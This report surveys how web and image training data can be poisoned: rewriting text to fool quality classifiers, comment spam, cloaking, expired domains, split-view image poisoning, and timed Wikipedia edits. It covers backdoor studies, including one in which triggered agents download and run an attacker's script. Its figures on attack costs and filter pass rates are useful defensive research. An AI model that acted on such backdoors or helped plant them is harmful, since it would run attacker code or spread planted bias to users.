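Quality classifiers can even be trained with AI-written text as their examples of good writing. For one of the classifiers in *GneissWeb* (2025), another recipe for training data, 190,000 of the 200,000 good examples were textbooks, stories, blog posts and how-to articles written by a language model. This makes sense if the aim is to find clear, informative text, but the classifier cannot defend against AI-written spam because it has learned to prefer pages that read like a model's output.

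### Secrecy, updates and corrections

A spammer can learn how SpamBrain treats a page only by publishing it, but can test a page before publishing it on the DCLM, FineWeb-Edu and Olmo 3 classifiers, which are public. Keeping a filter secret protects a company less if the filter resembles a public one. *The FineWeb Datasets* reports that the developers of Llama 3 and of Microsoft's Phi-3 also used AI ratings to find educational pages. Classifiers trained on different examples can disagree, so it is uncertain how well a text written for one filter would do on another company's.

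Google can update SpamBrain and apply the new version to pages that the old one let through. A training-data classifier usually runs once, when a developer builds the dataset, but the dataset may be used for years and passed to other projects. *SmolLM2* (2025), which describes a small language model, tested mixtures of FineWeb-Edu and DCLM's selection and found that 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM worked well. A project that reuses a dataset also takes on any mistakes in it, unless it filters the text again.

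The largest difference is who notices a mistake. Searchers can leave a useless page, block its site or report it, and Google uses the reports to improve its spam detection. A site owner who loses visitors has a reason to complain. No reader sees a page as it enters a corpus, and its author is unlikely to find out if a filter drops it. Developers learn about errors mainly from benchmark scores, which is why Ostendorff describes classifier quality as a proxy for benchmark performance. Benchmarks can miss errors, since a few hundred false pages about an obscure product would hardly change a model's score on school science questions.

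### Changing the style of a page

If the classifiers reward style, a page's score should rise when someone rewrites it without adding information. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) tested this on 100,000 pages from FineWeb. A language model rewrote each page in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information, and three classifiers scored both versions.

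| Classifier | Average rise in score | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 0.43 | 1.17 | 1.60 |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 0.41 | 1.18 | 1.59 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.30 | 1.19 | 1.49 |

Depending on the classifier, between 5% and just over 7% of the pages rose from a score of 2 or lower to at least 3, the usual threshold. With FineWeb-Edu's classifier, average scores rose in all 26 subject areas examined. Some of the increase may be deserved, because a clearer version of a page can be better training text, and the automatic rewriting may have changed the content of some pages. The agreement among the three classifiers is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they all use the same underlying text model.

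Part of the problem is the AI ratings these classifiers learn from. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked students to rate 100 pages using the FineWeb-Edu instructions. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than Llama's. The researchers had chosen pages whose scores changed a lot after rewriting, so the gap could be smaller on ordinary pages.

A penalty for suspicious style has its own cost if honest authors write in that style too. Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, analyse this for AI search engines, where authors rewrite pages to get cited. In simplified notation, they find that the best strength for the penalty is

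max(0, (B − cρ)/K)

where B is the benefit of suppressing manipulated pages, ρ is the correlation between manipulation and real quality, and c and K are positive constants. As the two become harder to tell apart, ρ rises and the best penalty shrinks. Once ρ reaches B/c, the platform does better with no penalty at all. The result comes from a simplified model of small changes, but a quality filter for training data faces a similar trade-off.

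Xu and colleagues also simulated five rounds in which authors rewrote shopping pages while a platform adjusted its defence. The pages got worse and accumulated claims that the originals did not support. The researchers propose a remedy that rewards checkable facts as well as penalising manipulation. It beat the best alternative by an average of 12.1 percentage points on a combined score for defence and usefulness. But it checks a rewritten page against the original, so it would not detect a false claim that was already in the original.

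### Fluent text that is false

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether false text can pass. The researchers studied tools that website owners use against AI crawlers. One of these, Poison Fountain, gives crawlers readable text and code that contain deliberate errors. The researchers collected 2,000 of its responses in August 2026 and checked a sample by hand. About 70% of the text documents contained at least one defect, such as an invented fact or broken reasoning.

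DCLM's classifier put 42.6% of the Poison Fountain documents above the threshold for keeping a page, compared with 11.2% of real English web pages. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also gave the false text a slightly higher average score than pages from FineWeb, 1.21 against 1.14. This is probably because most of the false text reads like technical documentation, which looks educational.

A classifier is only one step in building a corpus, so Zhang and colleagues also ran the text through the complete filter sets of FineWeb, DCLM and C4, an older public corpus. FineWeb and C4 rely on rules, while DCLM combines rules with its classifier. The researchers ran crude nonsense from Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, through the same filters.

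| Text | Kept by FineWeb | Kept by C4 | Kept by DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Nepenthes nonsense (imitating web text) | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Pages already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

DCLM's filters removed almost all of the false text, but for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Most of the Poison Fountain documents that the filters dropped failed a single rule, which requires most words on a page to contain a letter. Technical writing is full of numbers and symbols, and real documentation failed the rule even more often than the Poison Fountain documents did. False text in ordinary prose would pass it. DCLM also kept very little text of any kind, including just 1.2% of the pages that FineWeb had already accepted.

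For code, the filters made almost no difference. Zhang and colleagues applied the filtering rules behind StarCoder2, a programming model, and 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code passed. The rate for unfiltered code from the software-sharing site GitHub was 95.0%. Among the hand-checked code samples, 66.5% were defective before filtering and 65.2% afterwards.

They also took three published poisoning attacks that had worked on real models and compared each poisoned text with its clean original. The share that passed the quality filter differed by at most 6.4 percentage points, and the poisoned versions sometimes passed more often. A quality filter therefore does little to separate a normal document from a copy with a small harmful change. Pages with public comments can also get through. Graf and colleagues found that 47.1% of those they tested passed Olmo 3's quality filter.

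Some output from these tools has already reached public archives. Zhang and colleagues found 564 different documents from three such sources in Common Crawl's archives for the first half of 2026. They also found one Nepenthes page in the released FineWeb corpus, after searching two monthly crawls with more than 443 million documents. This shows generated nonsense can get into a real corpus, but a single page is not evidence of harm. The researchers did not train a model on any of the tools' output.

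### What the filters still stop

Nait Saada and colleagues argue that quality classifiers work mainly by removing bad text, and that the text they keep need not closely resemble the good examples. This filtering is useful, though it doesn't check whether the text is true. Zhang and colleagues built nonsense pages in a tidy format, and 91.9% of them passed FineWeb's rules, but DCLM's filters rejected practically all of them. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), an experiment with hidden patterns in training data, a quality classifier from the chipmaker NVIDIA rated all the poisoned texts as low quality. The researchers had not tried to disguise these texts, so the result is little evidence of how well the classifier would catch disguised ones.

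The filtering is also cheap. Scoring all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb took 6,000 hours of Nvidia H100 time. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that is $12,000, a small part of the cost of training a large model.

The more pages a filter removes, the more an attacker has to get into the crawl. Souly and colleagues needed 250 poisoned documents to create their backdoor. If those documents passed the filters at the same rates as Poison Fountain text, an attacker would have to get about 500 pages into the crawl to poison C4, about 1,900 for FineWeb and around 250,000 for DCLM. The DCLM figure is very rough because it rests on a single document that passed. An attacker who tested drafts on the public filters first would probably need far fewer pages. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz rewrote 100,000 pages with a freely available model, so writing the extra pages is no longer much of an obstacle.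 Getting a crawler to collect them may be harder, unless the attacker can post the text on sites the crawler already visits.

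## Comment spam as a route into training data

A quality classifier scores a whole page, so a short comment under a good article can enter a corpus along with the article. Spammers who posted comments on blogs in the early 2000s mostly wanted the links in them to raise a site's search ranking. Search engines stopped counting those links in 2005, but the text of the comments stayed on the page, where a language model can still learn from it.

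### What the nofollow tag changed

Anyone could use a comment form to get a free link from a respected blog. In *Preventing comment spam* (2005), Google announced that it would stop giving credit to links that carried a new tag, nofollow. Blog software would add the tag to every link a visitor posted. The makers of WordPress, Blogger and LiveJournal signed up at once, and MSN Search and Yahoo supported the plan. A tagged link did not count against the linked site, but the spammer gained nothing from it.

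In *rel=“nofollow”*, a blog post written the day before the announcement, Willison (2005) was optimistic that the tag would help. He also mentioned Mark Pilgrim's prediction that spammers would carry on anyway, in case they hit an undefended site. Pilgrim was right, and Google later closed comments on its own blog for website owners, where most comments were off-topic or spam, according to Search Engine Land's *Nofollow couldn’t save the Google webmaster blog from comment spam*.

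The tag applies only to the link. In Google's example, a comment advertising a pharmacy has the same words with or without the tag. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* page explains that its crawler honours nofollow for links, but that the tag is not meant to block access to content. The crawler therefore stores the comment with the rest of the page, and a developer who extracts the text gets the spammer's words.

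An early blog post, *I'm worried about adversarial training data*, predicted that people would start writing spam for language models instead of for human readers. It describes an experiment that mixed 100 copies of one recommendation for a fictional app into about 52,000 examples for fine-tuning GPT-2, a small early model. The model then recommended the app even in reply to questions that the copies did not contain. Ten copies did not work reliably. The copies were added directly to the training data, so the experiment did not show whether a comment on a public website would ever reach a model.

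### From comment form to corpus

Graf and colleagues estimated this with a method they call HALFLIFE, which multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment is extracted) × P(page passes the filters)

For the first, they scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl archive and found comment software on 3.4% of them.

For the second, they used archived pages to avoid posting on real sites. They replaced the pages' comments with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, then ran the text extraction tool used for Olmo 3. The planted text remained in 71.9% of cases.

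For the third, they put the extracted pages through Olmo 3's filters. The general rules passed 28.8% of the pages, the English-language checks passed 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier passed 47.1% of what remained, so about 5.5% of the pages passed all three. A filter for duplicate documents made no difference.

The product 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 is about 0.0013, so an attacker who tried to comment on pages chosen at random from the crawl would get a comment into the corpus in about 0.13% of attempts.

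The filters seem to respond mainly to the host page. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted ones. Graf and colleagues also had OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds with feedback from the filters, but the comments did not survive significantly more often. An attacker can adjust a whole page to suit a public classifier, but a comment is probably too small a part of the page to change its score much.

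The 3.4% figure probably overstates how many pages a stranger can write on. In a larger count from the same crawl, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comment software (23%) accepted comments without an account. Archived pages also do not show whether a site has a spam filter or a moderator. Because the researchers started from pages already in the crawl, their estimate leaves out the chance that the crawler does not return after the attacker posts.

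### Why adverts do not get through

Adverts are an unlikely route into Common Crawl's archive, even though anyone can buy space on other people's pages through an advertising network without asking the site's owner. Common Crawl saves the page as the server sends it, and the advert loads only when a visitor's browser runs the page's scripts. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no text adverts. Almost 93% of the slots were empty.

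Some other crawlers do run scripts, so the researchers revisited 10,000 pages with one of those. Most advert slots now filled, but about three quarters of them held a frame from another website, whose contents the browser hides from the host page for security reasons. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but advertisers had written none of it. Two thirds was Google's suggested topics for slots without an advert, and the rest was stray code.

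Web developers built these barriers for speed and security, but they also happen to keep advertisers' text out of training data. The finding does not cover sponsored articles or other adverts the site's owner places on the page.

### Why 250 documents were enough

Whether 0.13% is a lot depends on how many poisoned documents an attacker needs. Souly and colleagues put the number at about 250 for their gibberish backdoor. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of normal text, then the trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. They trained 36 models on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They trained another 36, all of the two smaller sizes, on half or double that amount. Under the 20-token rule, the 13-billion-parameter model read more than 20 times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter one, but the same number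 of poisoned documents.

The backdoor test measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, a score for how unpredictable the text is. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was visibly broken. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was over 200 at every model size by the end of training.

The researchers' main explanation is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the extra clean text. The type of trigger probably helps too, because it almost never appears in ordinary documents, so training on them does little to make the model unlearn the response. In further tests on a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, even though the poisoned share of the text varied from 0.1% to 5%. The attack needed more poisoned examples when they were bunched together, which suggests that the number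 of separate training updates containing poison matters.

Other work supports the general finding but not 250 as a universal threshold. *TARE* (2026) also found that the effect levelled off at 250 documents, in a model with 410 million parameters. *SilentCall* (2026) used 161 fine-tuning runs to try to make a 4-billion-parameter model secretly call a software tool. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share, but no run succeeded with fewer than 750, even when poisoned examples made up almost half of the data. Success became common from about 1,000.

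The evidence from the largest training runs comes from *Gaperon* (2025), a set of open French and English models with up to 24 billion parameters, trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. The developers planted harmless triggers that switch the output language. The triggers worked about 90% of the time in the smallest model and 99% in the largest.

### The cost in comments

To get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus at a success rate of 0.0013, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages (250 / 0.0013). Most of those pages would have no comment form, and software can skip them, so the attacker would post about 6,300 comments.

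| Situation | Random pages tried | Comments posted |
|---|---|---|
| Current Olmo 3 filters | 190,000 | 6,300 |
| Attacker uses only forms that need no account | 840,000 | 6,300 |
| New filter removes 90% of the planted comments that now pass | 1.9 million | 63,000 |
| New filter removes 99% of them | 19 million | 630,000 |

A filter that removes 90% of what now passes, or a moderation system that deletes nine comments out of ten, therefore forces an attacker to post ten times as many comments. That would be a heavy burden for someone typing by hand but a lighter one for a program. The extra comments also give site owners and developers more chances to notice a pattern.

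A larger corpus doesn't protect against poisoning if the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays constant. Under the older assumption that an attacker needs 0.1% of the text, the amount needed grows with the corpus, and poisoning Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion tokens would take almost 6 billion tokens, or more than 100 million comments of the length Graf and colleagues used.

Nobody has shown, though, that 250 short comments can create a backdoor. The comments that survived in one study were short, fluent questions and answers. The 250 documents in the other averaged 1,680 tokens each and consisted largely of gibberish, which a site owner would probably delete and a filter might reject.

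### What rewriting removes

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested whether planted text survives this step. For each type of attack, they took about 300 documents that had passed the filters and had GPT-4o mini paraphrase them in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted text | Share of documents in which it survived |
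|---|---|
| Trigger followed by gibberish | 1.2% |
| Trigger followed by a repetition of the question | 1.0% |
| Trigger attached to a harmful request | 6.7% |
| Claim that one company is better than another | 65.3% |

Rewriting removed almost everything that depended on an exact string of characters. It kept about two thirds of the false or biased claims, because a good paraphrase preserves a text's claims. In the harmful exchanges, 70% of the answers survived, although most of the triggers did not. Rewriting is a useful defence against backdoors that rely on exact strings, but a weak one against propaganda. It helps only if the developer does not also train on the original page.

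### Planted opinions in trained models

Graf and colleagues therefore used biased claims when they trained models on poisoned text. They chose three pairs of rivals (Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna) and wrote short exchanges that favoured the first of each pair. The exchanges made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens for models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They then checked how often each model gave a higher probability to a new sentence favouring the chosen company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Models trained on clean text did so a little over half the time.

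The table gives the percentage-point increase over a clean model of the same size, before and after instruction tuning. Instruction tuning is a later stage of training that uses example conversations to teach the model to behave like an assistant. These conversations contained no poison.

| Model size | Poisoned share of tokens | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | +3.0 | +1.8 |
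| 65 million | 0.01% | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | +19.0 | +2.6 |

At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of the bias after tuning and the two largest kept less than 15%. The test used only 20 new questions for each pair of companies, so a remaining difference of two or three points could be noise. The exchanges in this table were labeled as conversations between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily spot. When the researchers removed the labels, so that the text looked more like a normal comment, the largest model's bias was +18.2 points before tuning and −0.3 after.

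The results before tuning fit the idea that the amount of poison matters more than its share. The larger models trained on more text, so the same percentage meant more poisoned tokens. The 65-million-parameter model trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens at the 0.01% rate, and its preference shifted by 9.5 points. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on about 520,000 at the 0.001% rate, and its preference shifted by 11.2 points.

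But 520,000 tokens is about 10,000 short comments, 40 times as many as the 250 documents in the cost estimate. An attacker would have to post around 250,000 comments to get that many into a corpus, and the developer's tuning of the model would then remove most of the effect. On these figures, comment spam is an expensive way to change an assistant's answers about a car maker.

### Poison that survived later training

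Other experiments found more lasting effects. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) were the first to follow poisoned data from pretraining through to a finished chatbot. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then tuned the models on clean conversations and on people's preferences between answers. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after this tuning. One made the models produce gibberish after a trigger, another made them reveal their hidden instructions after a trigger, and the third made them favour a chosen product or false fact. The gibberish attack worked even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned. The fourth attack, meant to make models answer harmful requests, did not survive the tuning.

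The lasting bias towards products and false facts conflicts with Graf and colleagues' findings. The two groups used different models, questions and tuning data, and neither tested which of these caused the different results.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour. They trained models as agents that run commands on a user's computer, and planted a backdoor that made them download and run an attacker's script. Most of the successful poison was ordinary prose, such as technical notes, that stated the link between trigger and command as fact. After pretraining, the models went through three stages of clean training, the last of which rewarded them for completing real command-line tasks.

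One trigger was a rare string of characters. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in a user's request without the attacker doing anything. The researchers gave each model 32 attempts at every prompt and counted the attack as successful if any attempt produced the malicious command.

| Model size | Rare string | Ordinary file path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 13.1% |
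| 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 10.5% | 92.7% |

These figures are for the prose version after all the clean training, with 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned. The file-path backdoor in the largest model hardly changed between the first clean stage (92.0%) and the last (92.7%). Poisoned conversation transcripts, the format used in earlier work, reached only 3.2% with the same trigger and model. Models trained without poisoned text never produced the command. These results make filtering look more difficult, because the prose is more effective than the transcripts and harder to recognise.

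Later training therefore had less effect as size increased in this experiment, but more effect in the one on company preferences. One likely reason is that tuning on ordinary conversations affects how a model answers all sorts of questions, including comparisons between companies, but those conversations contain nothing about a secret trigger. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training teaches an agent to use its tools without correcting the false rule it learned earlier.

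A dose of 0.1% is about 500,000 documents in this experiment, far more than a commenter could easily plant. With 2,500 documents, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of prompts in the 4-billion-parameter model. That figure is imprecise, because it comes from a single run and a run with 20 times as many documents reached only 0.8%. The documents averaged about 200 tokens, the length of a long comment. If they survived as often as the comments in HALFLIFE, an attacker would have to try about 1.9 million random pages to plant 2,500 of them. The researchers placed their documents directly in the corpus and did not test planting them through comments.

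### Removing the backdoor or the comment

Further training on clean text weakens a backdoor slowly, so some researchers have looked for a faster way to remove one without knowing its trigger. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models and then trained the models to ignore one trigger at a time. This often weakened the other backdoors. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, removing the trigger for German also suppressed the one for French, whereas equally brief training on clean text did not.

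A developer could therefore plant a harmless backdoor and then remove it, hoping this also removes an attacker's unknown one. But the method did little against backdoors that made the model output a fixed sentence. The malicious command in the agent experiment was also a fixed string, so that backdoor might be harder to remove too.

Keeping planted comments out of the corpus would be safer. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers remove comments when they extract a page's text, or filter them separately from the article. Developers could also compare copies of a page from different crawls and treat newly added comments with more suspicion. Site owners could require accounts, use moderation tools and limit how fast anyone can post. WordPress runs 85% of the pages with comments, so a change to its software could have a wide effect, as the nofollow change did.

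Removing all comments would keep out more poison than a filter that catches 90% of the planted ones, and nobody would have to recognise the poison. It would also discard the useful text that readers add below articles. The loss would be much greater on forums, where the posts are the main content.

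## Cloaking and expired domains

Spam filters and quality classifiers check the copy of a page that a crawler downloaded. People or models may end up using a different version, because the site's owner can send other visitors different content and anyone who later buys the domain can replace the page.

### How a site tells crawlers from people

A cloaking site has to work out who is requesting a page before sending one. The easiest clue is the user agent, a line of text that a browser or crawler sends to identify itself, such as "Googlebot" for Google's crawler. A site can also compare the visitor's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, with a list of addresses that search engines use. Or it can check which page the visitor came from and show a scam only to people who arrive from search results. Some sites show the scam only on a first visit, which makes it harder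 to investigate later.

*Cloak and Dagger* (Wang, Savage and Voelker, 2011) gives an example from May 2011. A Google search for a celebrity's Twitter account returned a page whose Google preview showed text and pictures about her. People who clicked on it from a Windows computer arrived at a page promoting fake antivirus software. When the researchers visited again using a crawler's user agent, they got the site's harmless home page.

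Spammers could buy cloaking software. *Cloak of Visibility* (Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues, 2016) described ten cloaking packages obtained through underground forums, priced from $167 to $13,188. Three of the packages used the same list of 54,166 crawler addresses, whose seller charged $350 a year for twice-daily updates. Another listed more than 50 million addresses belonging to security companies, universities, hosting providers and others.

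### Comparing copies of a page

The usual way to detect cloaking is to fetch a page as different kinds of visitor and compare the results. In *Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web*, Wu and Davison compared the copy sent to a crawler with the copy sent to a browser. They used a quick filter to find suspicious pages, then a classifier to identify which were cloaked. Honest pages also change between visits, because of news, adverts and new comments, so a detector has to distinguish these changes from cloaking.

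Wang and colleagues built a system called Dagger that did this in four steps.

1. Fetch the page as a Windows user who has clicked on a search result, and again as Googlebot.
2. Drop the page if the two copies have nearly the same text. Almost 90% of pages were near-copies.
3. Compare the user's copy with the snippet, the extract that appears under a search result. The search engine takes the snippet from its own copy, so it shows what the real crawler received. Drop the page if enough of the snippet also appears in the user's copy.
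4. Compare the structure of the two copies, which changes less often than the text, and flag the page if they differ a lot.

Dagger also visited sites a third time, as a user who had not clicked on a search result, to find out which kind of cloaking they used. The researchers checked samples of the flagged results by hand and found that 29 of 317 from Google and 9 of 75 from Yahoo were harmless, although those sites did send crawlers different content.

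Dagger did not crawl from a Google IP address, so a site that checked addresses could tell that its Googlebot was fake. Duan, Wang and Lee (2017) state in *Cloaker Catcher* that existing methods cannot detect cloaking by IP address. Wang, Savage and Voelker had argued that the lack of a Google address made little difference in practice, because the site still has to send the fake crawler something. A harmless page would reveal the cloaking, because it would differ from the scam that users see. Sending the scam would hide the cloaking but expose the scam to security researchers.

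To test the argument, the researchers revisited 20,000 cloaked pages through Google Translate, which fetches pages from a Google address. More than half of the pages used address checks, and Dagger had detected every one. But the sample included only pages already identified as cloaked, so it provides little evidence about pages that Dagger missed. Google's security team also reported a rise in this kind of cloaking on malicious sites. According to Dark Reading's *Google Report*, the team made its scanners imitate ordinary visitors.

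### How common it was and how long it lasted

Dagger collected the top 100 results for trending topics and for medicines from March to August 2011. The table gives the average share of results that were cloaked. The figures for trending topics end on 4 May.

| Searches | Google | Yahoo | Bing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trending topics | 1.11% | 0.84% | 0.25% |
| Medicines | 9.4% | 7.7% | 4.0% |

The share of cloaked results depended heavily on the query. On Google, 61% of the results for one Viagra search were cloaked, compared with 7% for the median medicine query. Spammers can spend months getting pages to rank for a drug's name, whereas a trending search stays popular for only a few days.

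Nearly 40% of the cloaked results for trending topics dropped out of Google's top 100 within a day, compared with 20% of all results. After a week, about 65% of the cloaked results were gone, compared with 35% overall. Google responded more slowly to cloaked results for medicines, and only 30% of those dropped out within two days. Some of these pages may have dropped for reasons other than cloaking.

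The pages themselves lasted longer, and more than 80% were still cloaking a week later. Spammers often used hacked sites, whose owners saw their normal page unless they arrived through a search result. Wang and colleagues thought that about 12 hours of traffic from a popular search was probably enough to make the effort worthwhile, so search engines would need to react faster.

### Google's detection study

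Invernizzi and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, built a more thorough detector. It loaded each page as 11 different visitors, including Googlebot, a desktop browser and a phone browser, from Google's network, cloud servers, home connections and mobile networks. Each visitor loaded the page three times to show how much it changed by itself. A classifier then compared the copies' text, structure, images, appearance, topics and redirects.

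The researchers tested it on 75,079 pages from popular sites and 19,867 from counterfeit luxury shops known for cloaking. It classified 95.5% of the pages correctly, wrongly flagging 0.9% of those from popular sites and missing 18% of those from the shops. The true miss rate was probably lower, because some of the shops had closed or did not cloak.

Cloaked pages made up about a fifth of this test set, a much higher share than on most of the web. Suppose only 1% of pages are cloaked, roughly the share in Google's results for trending topics. Of 10,000 pages, the classifier would catch 82 of the 100 cloaked ones and wrongly flag 89 others, so about half of its warnings would be false. It is better suited to risky searches or to choosing pages for a second check than to banning pages automatically across the web.

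The detector found that 11.7% of the top 100 Google results for luxury brand searches were cloaked, as were 4.9% of the ads it checked for weight-loss products and popular mobile apps. About 22% of the cloaked search results changed what they showed depending on whether the visitor could run JavaScript, the code that makes pages interactive. Common Crawl does not run scripts, so it would often get a different page from the one people see.

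The smallest version the researchers considered workable used only a phone browser, a desktop browser and Googlebot, from Google and cloud addresses. It missed about twice as many cloaked pages as fuller versions. The researchers expected cloakers to adapt, and suggested comparing the search engine's copy of a page with what real visitors see. The search engine would attach a short summary of its copy to each link, and the user's browser would warn them if the page looked very different. Cloakers could not list every user's address, but frequently updated pages could cause false warnings, and small changes might go unnoticed.

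### What the buyer of an expired domain gets

A domain name expires unless its holder renews it. If a local charity forgets to renew, anyone can buy the domain, put a casino site there and benefit from the links that newspapers and public bodies once gave the charity.

TrustRank does not solve this problem, because it passes trust along old links even after the site they lead to changes owner. A lapsed domain could also keep some of its priority in Common Crawl. To prevent this, a search engine or crawler would have to detect the change of owner and discount the older links.

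Expired domains have uses beyond search rankings. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) cite cases in which people bought them to take over email accounts, exploit the names of defunct banks, or spread malware through code that other sites still loaded. Their own study examines buying domains to change what image models learn.

### Image datasets that contain only links

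Publishers of many large image datasets release only a web address and a caption for each picture, because storing and distributing the pictures would be expensive and raise copyright and privacy problems. People who want to train on the dataset download the pictures themselves, sometimes years later. If a domain on the list has expired by then, whoever buys it can supply different pictures, while the captions stay the same. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning.

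In 2022, they looked up the domains in ten datasets and estimated what share of the images someone could control by buying the cheapest domains. The table shows six of the datasets. The figures in the last column are minimums.

| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
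| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% |

In 2023, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (about 41,000) or COYO-700M (about 75,000). Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M had taken nearly a year to collect, so some of its domains had already lapsed when it was released.

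The researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset to see whether anyone was still downloading it. They returned an error message to every request, and in six months they recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

They tested the effect on their own copy of LAION-400M, changing only images from domains they could have bought for $1,000 in total. For each of ten target pictures, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model that matches pictures with text. The model misidentified six of the ten targets as the object they had chosen. In a second test, they made a safety filter label nine out of ten harmless pictures as unsafe. The text experiments by Souly and colleagues, which used 250 documents, also needed only a very small share of the data.

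Carlini and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had carried out such an attack. They searched CC-3M and LAION-400M for domains that had changed hands and now returned different pictures. The one real match, in CC-3M, belonged to a speculator who was showing adverts. The paper's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. The researchers replied that every large dataset released in the previous decade lacked those checks.

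### Edits timed for a Wikipedia snapshot

Many developers train on the full copy of Wikipedia that the site publishes twice a month, since it does not allow them to crawl its live pages. Volunteers often revert vandalism within minutes, but any vandalism present when Wikipedia copies an article stays in that copy permanently.

Making a snapshot of English Wikipedia took nearly a day. The software copied articles in a fixed order and at a steady speed, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when it would reach a given article to within about 30 minutes. A malicious edit would fail if it came after the article was copied, or so early that someone reverted it first. The researchers estimated that well-timed edits could have got into the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles, based on their prediction errors and 18 months of records on how quickly editors reverted changes.

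In 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict. An attacker is unlikely to poison that many articles, because Wikipedia limits editing speed and blocks abusive users. But an attacker interested in only a few articles could try again for each new snapshot. The researchers used only past records and made no edits.

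### Hashes, delays and who uses them

To stop split-view poisoning, Carlini and colleagues recommend that publishers add a cryptographic hash for each image. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing a single pixel changes the hash, and in practice nobody can make a different image with the same one. The program that downloads the dataset recomputes each image's hash and discards the image if the two hashes differ.

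The check also rejects harmless changes, because a hash shows only whether a file is identical. Websites often resize or compress their pictures, or replace them with sharper versions. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded 62% of the available images, nearly all of them probably harmless. A perceptual hash describes roughly what a picture looks like, so a picture can still match after small changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture that matches too.

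After the researchers contacted the publishers, CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B added hashes. The researchers also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains. Hashes only help if people check them. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them. COYO-700M has only perceptual hashes, and MMC4, RefinedWeb and OBELISC, all released after the paper first appeared, had none.

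Carlini and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia copy articles in a random order or wait before releasing the snapshot. Editors took an average of 2.5 hours to catch vandalism, so a random order spread over 24 hours would protect about 90% of articles (1 − 2.5/24). If Wikipedia instead held each copy and applied any corrections by trusted editors, it would remove 50% of bad edits with a five-minute wait and 90% with a one-day wait. Neither measure would stop a false edit that no one notices. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the vulnerability, but Carlini and colleagues do not report any change to the snapshots.

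These defences are harder to apply to Common Crawl because it has no approved version of each page to compare with a new crawl, and no editors who revert bad changes. It does store the text itself, so a new domain owner cannot alter an old archive.

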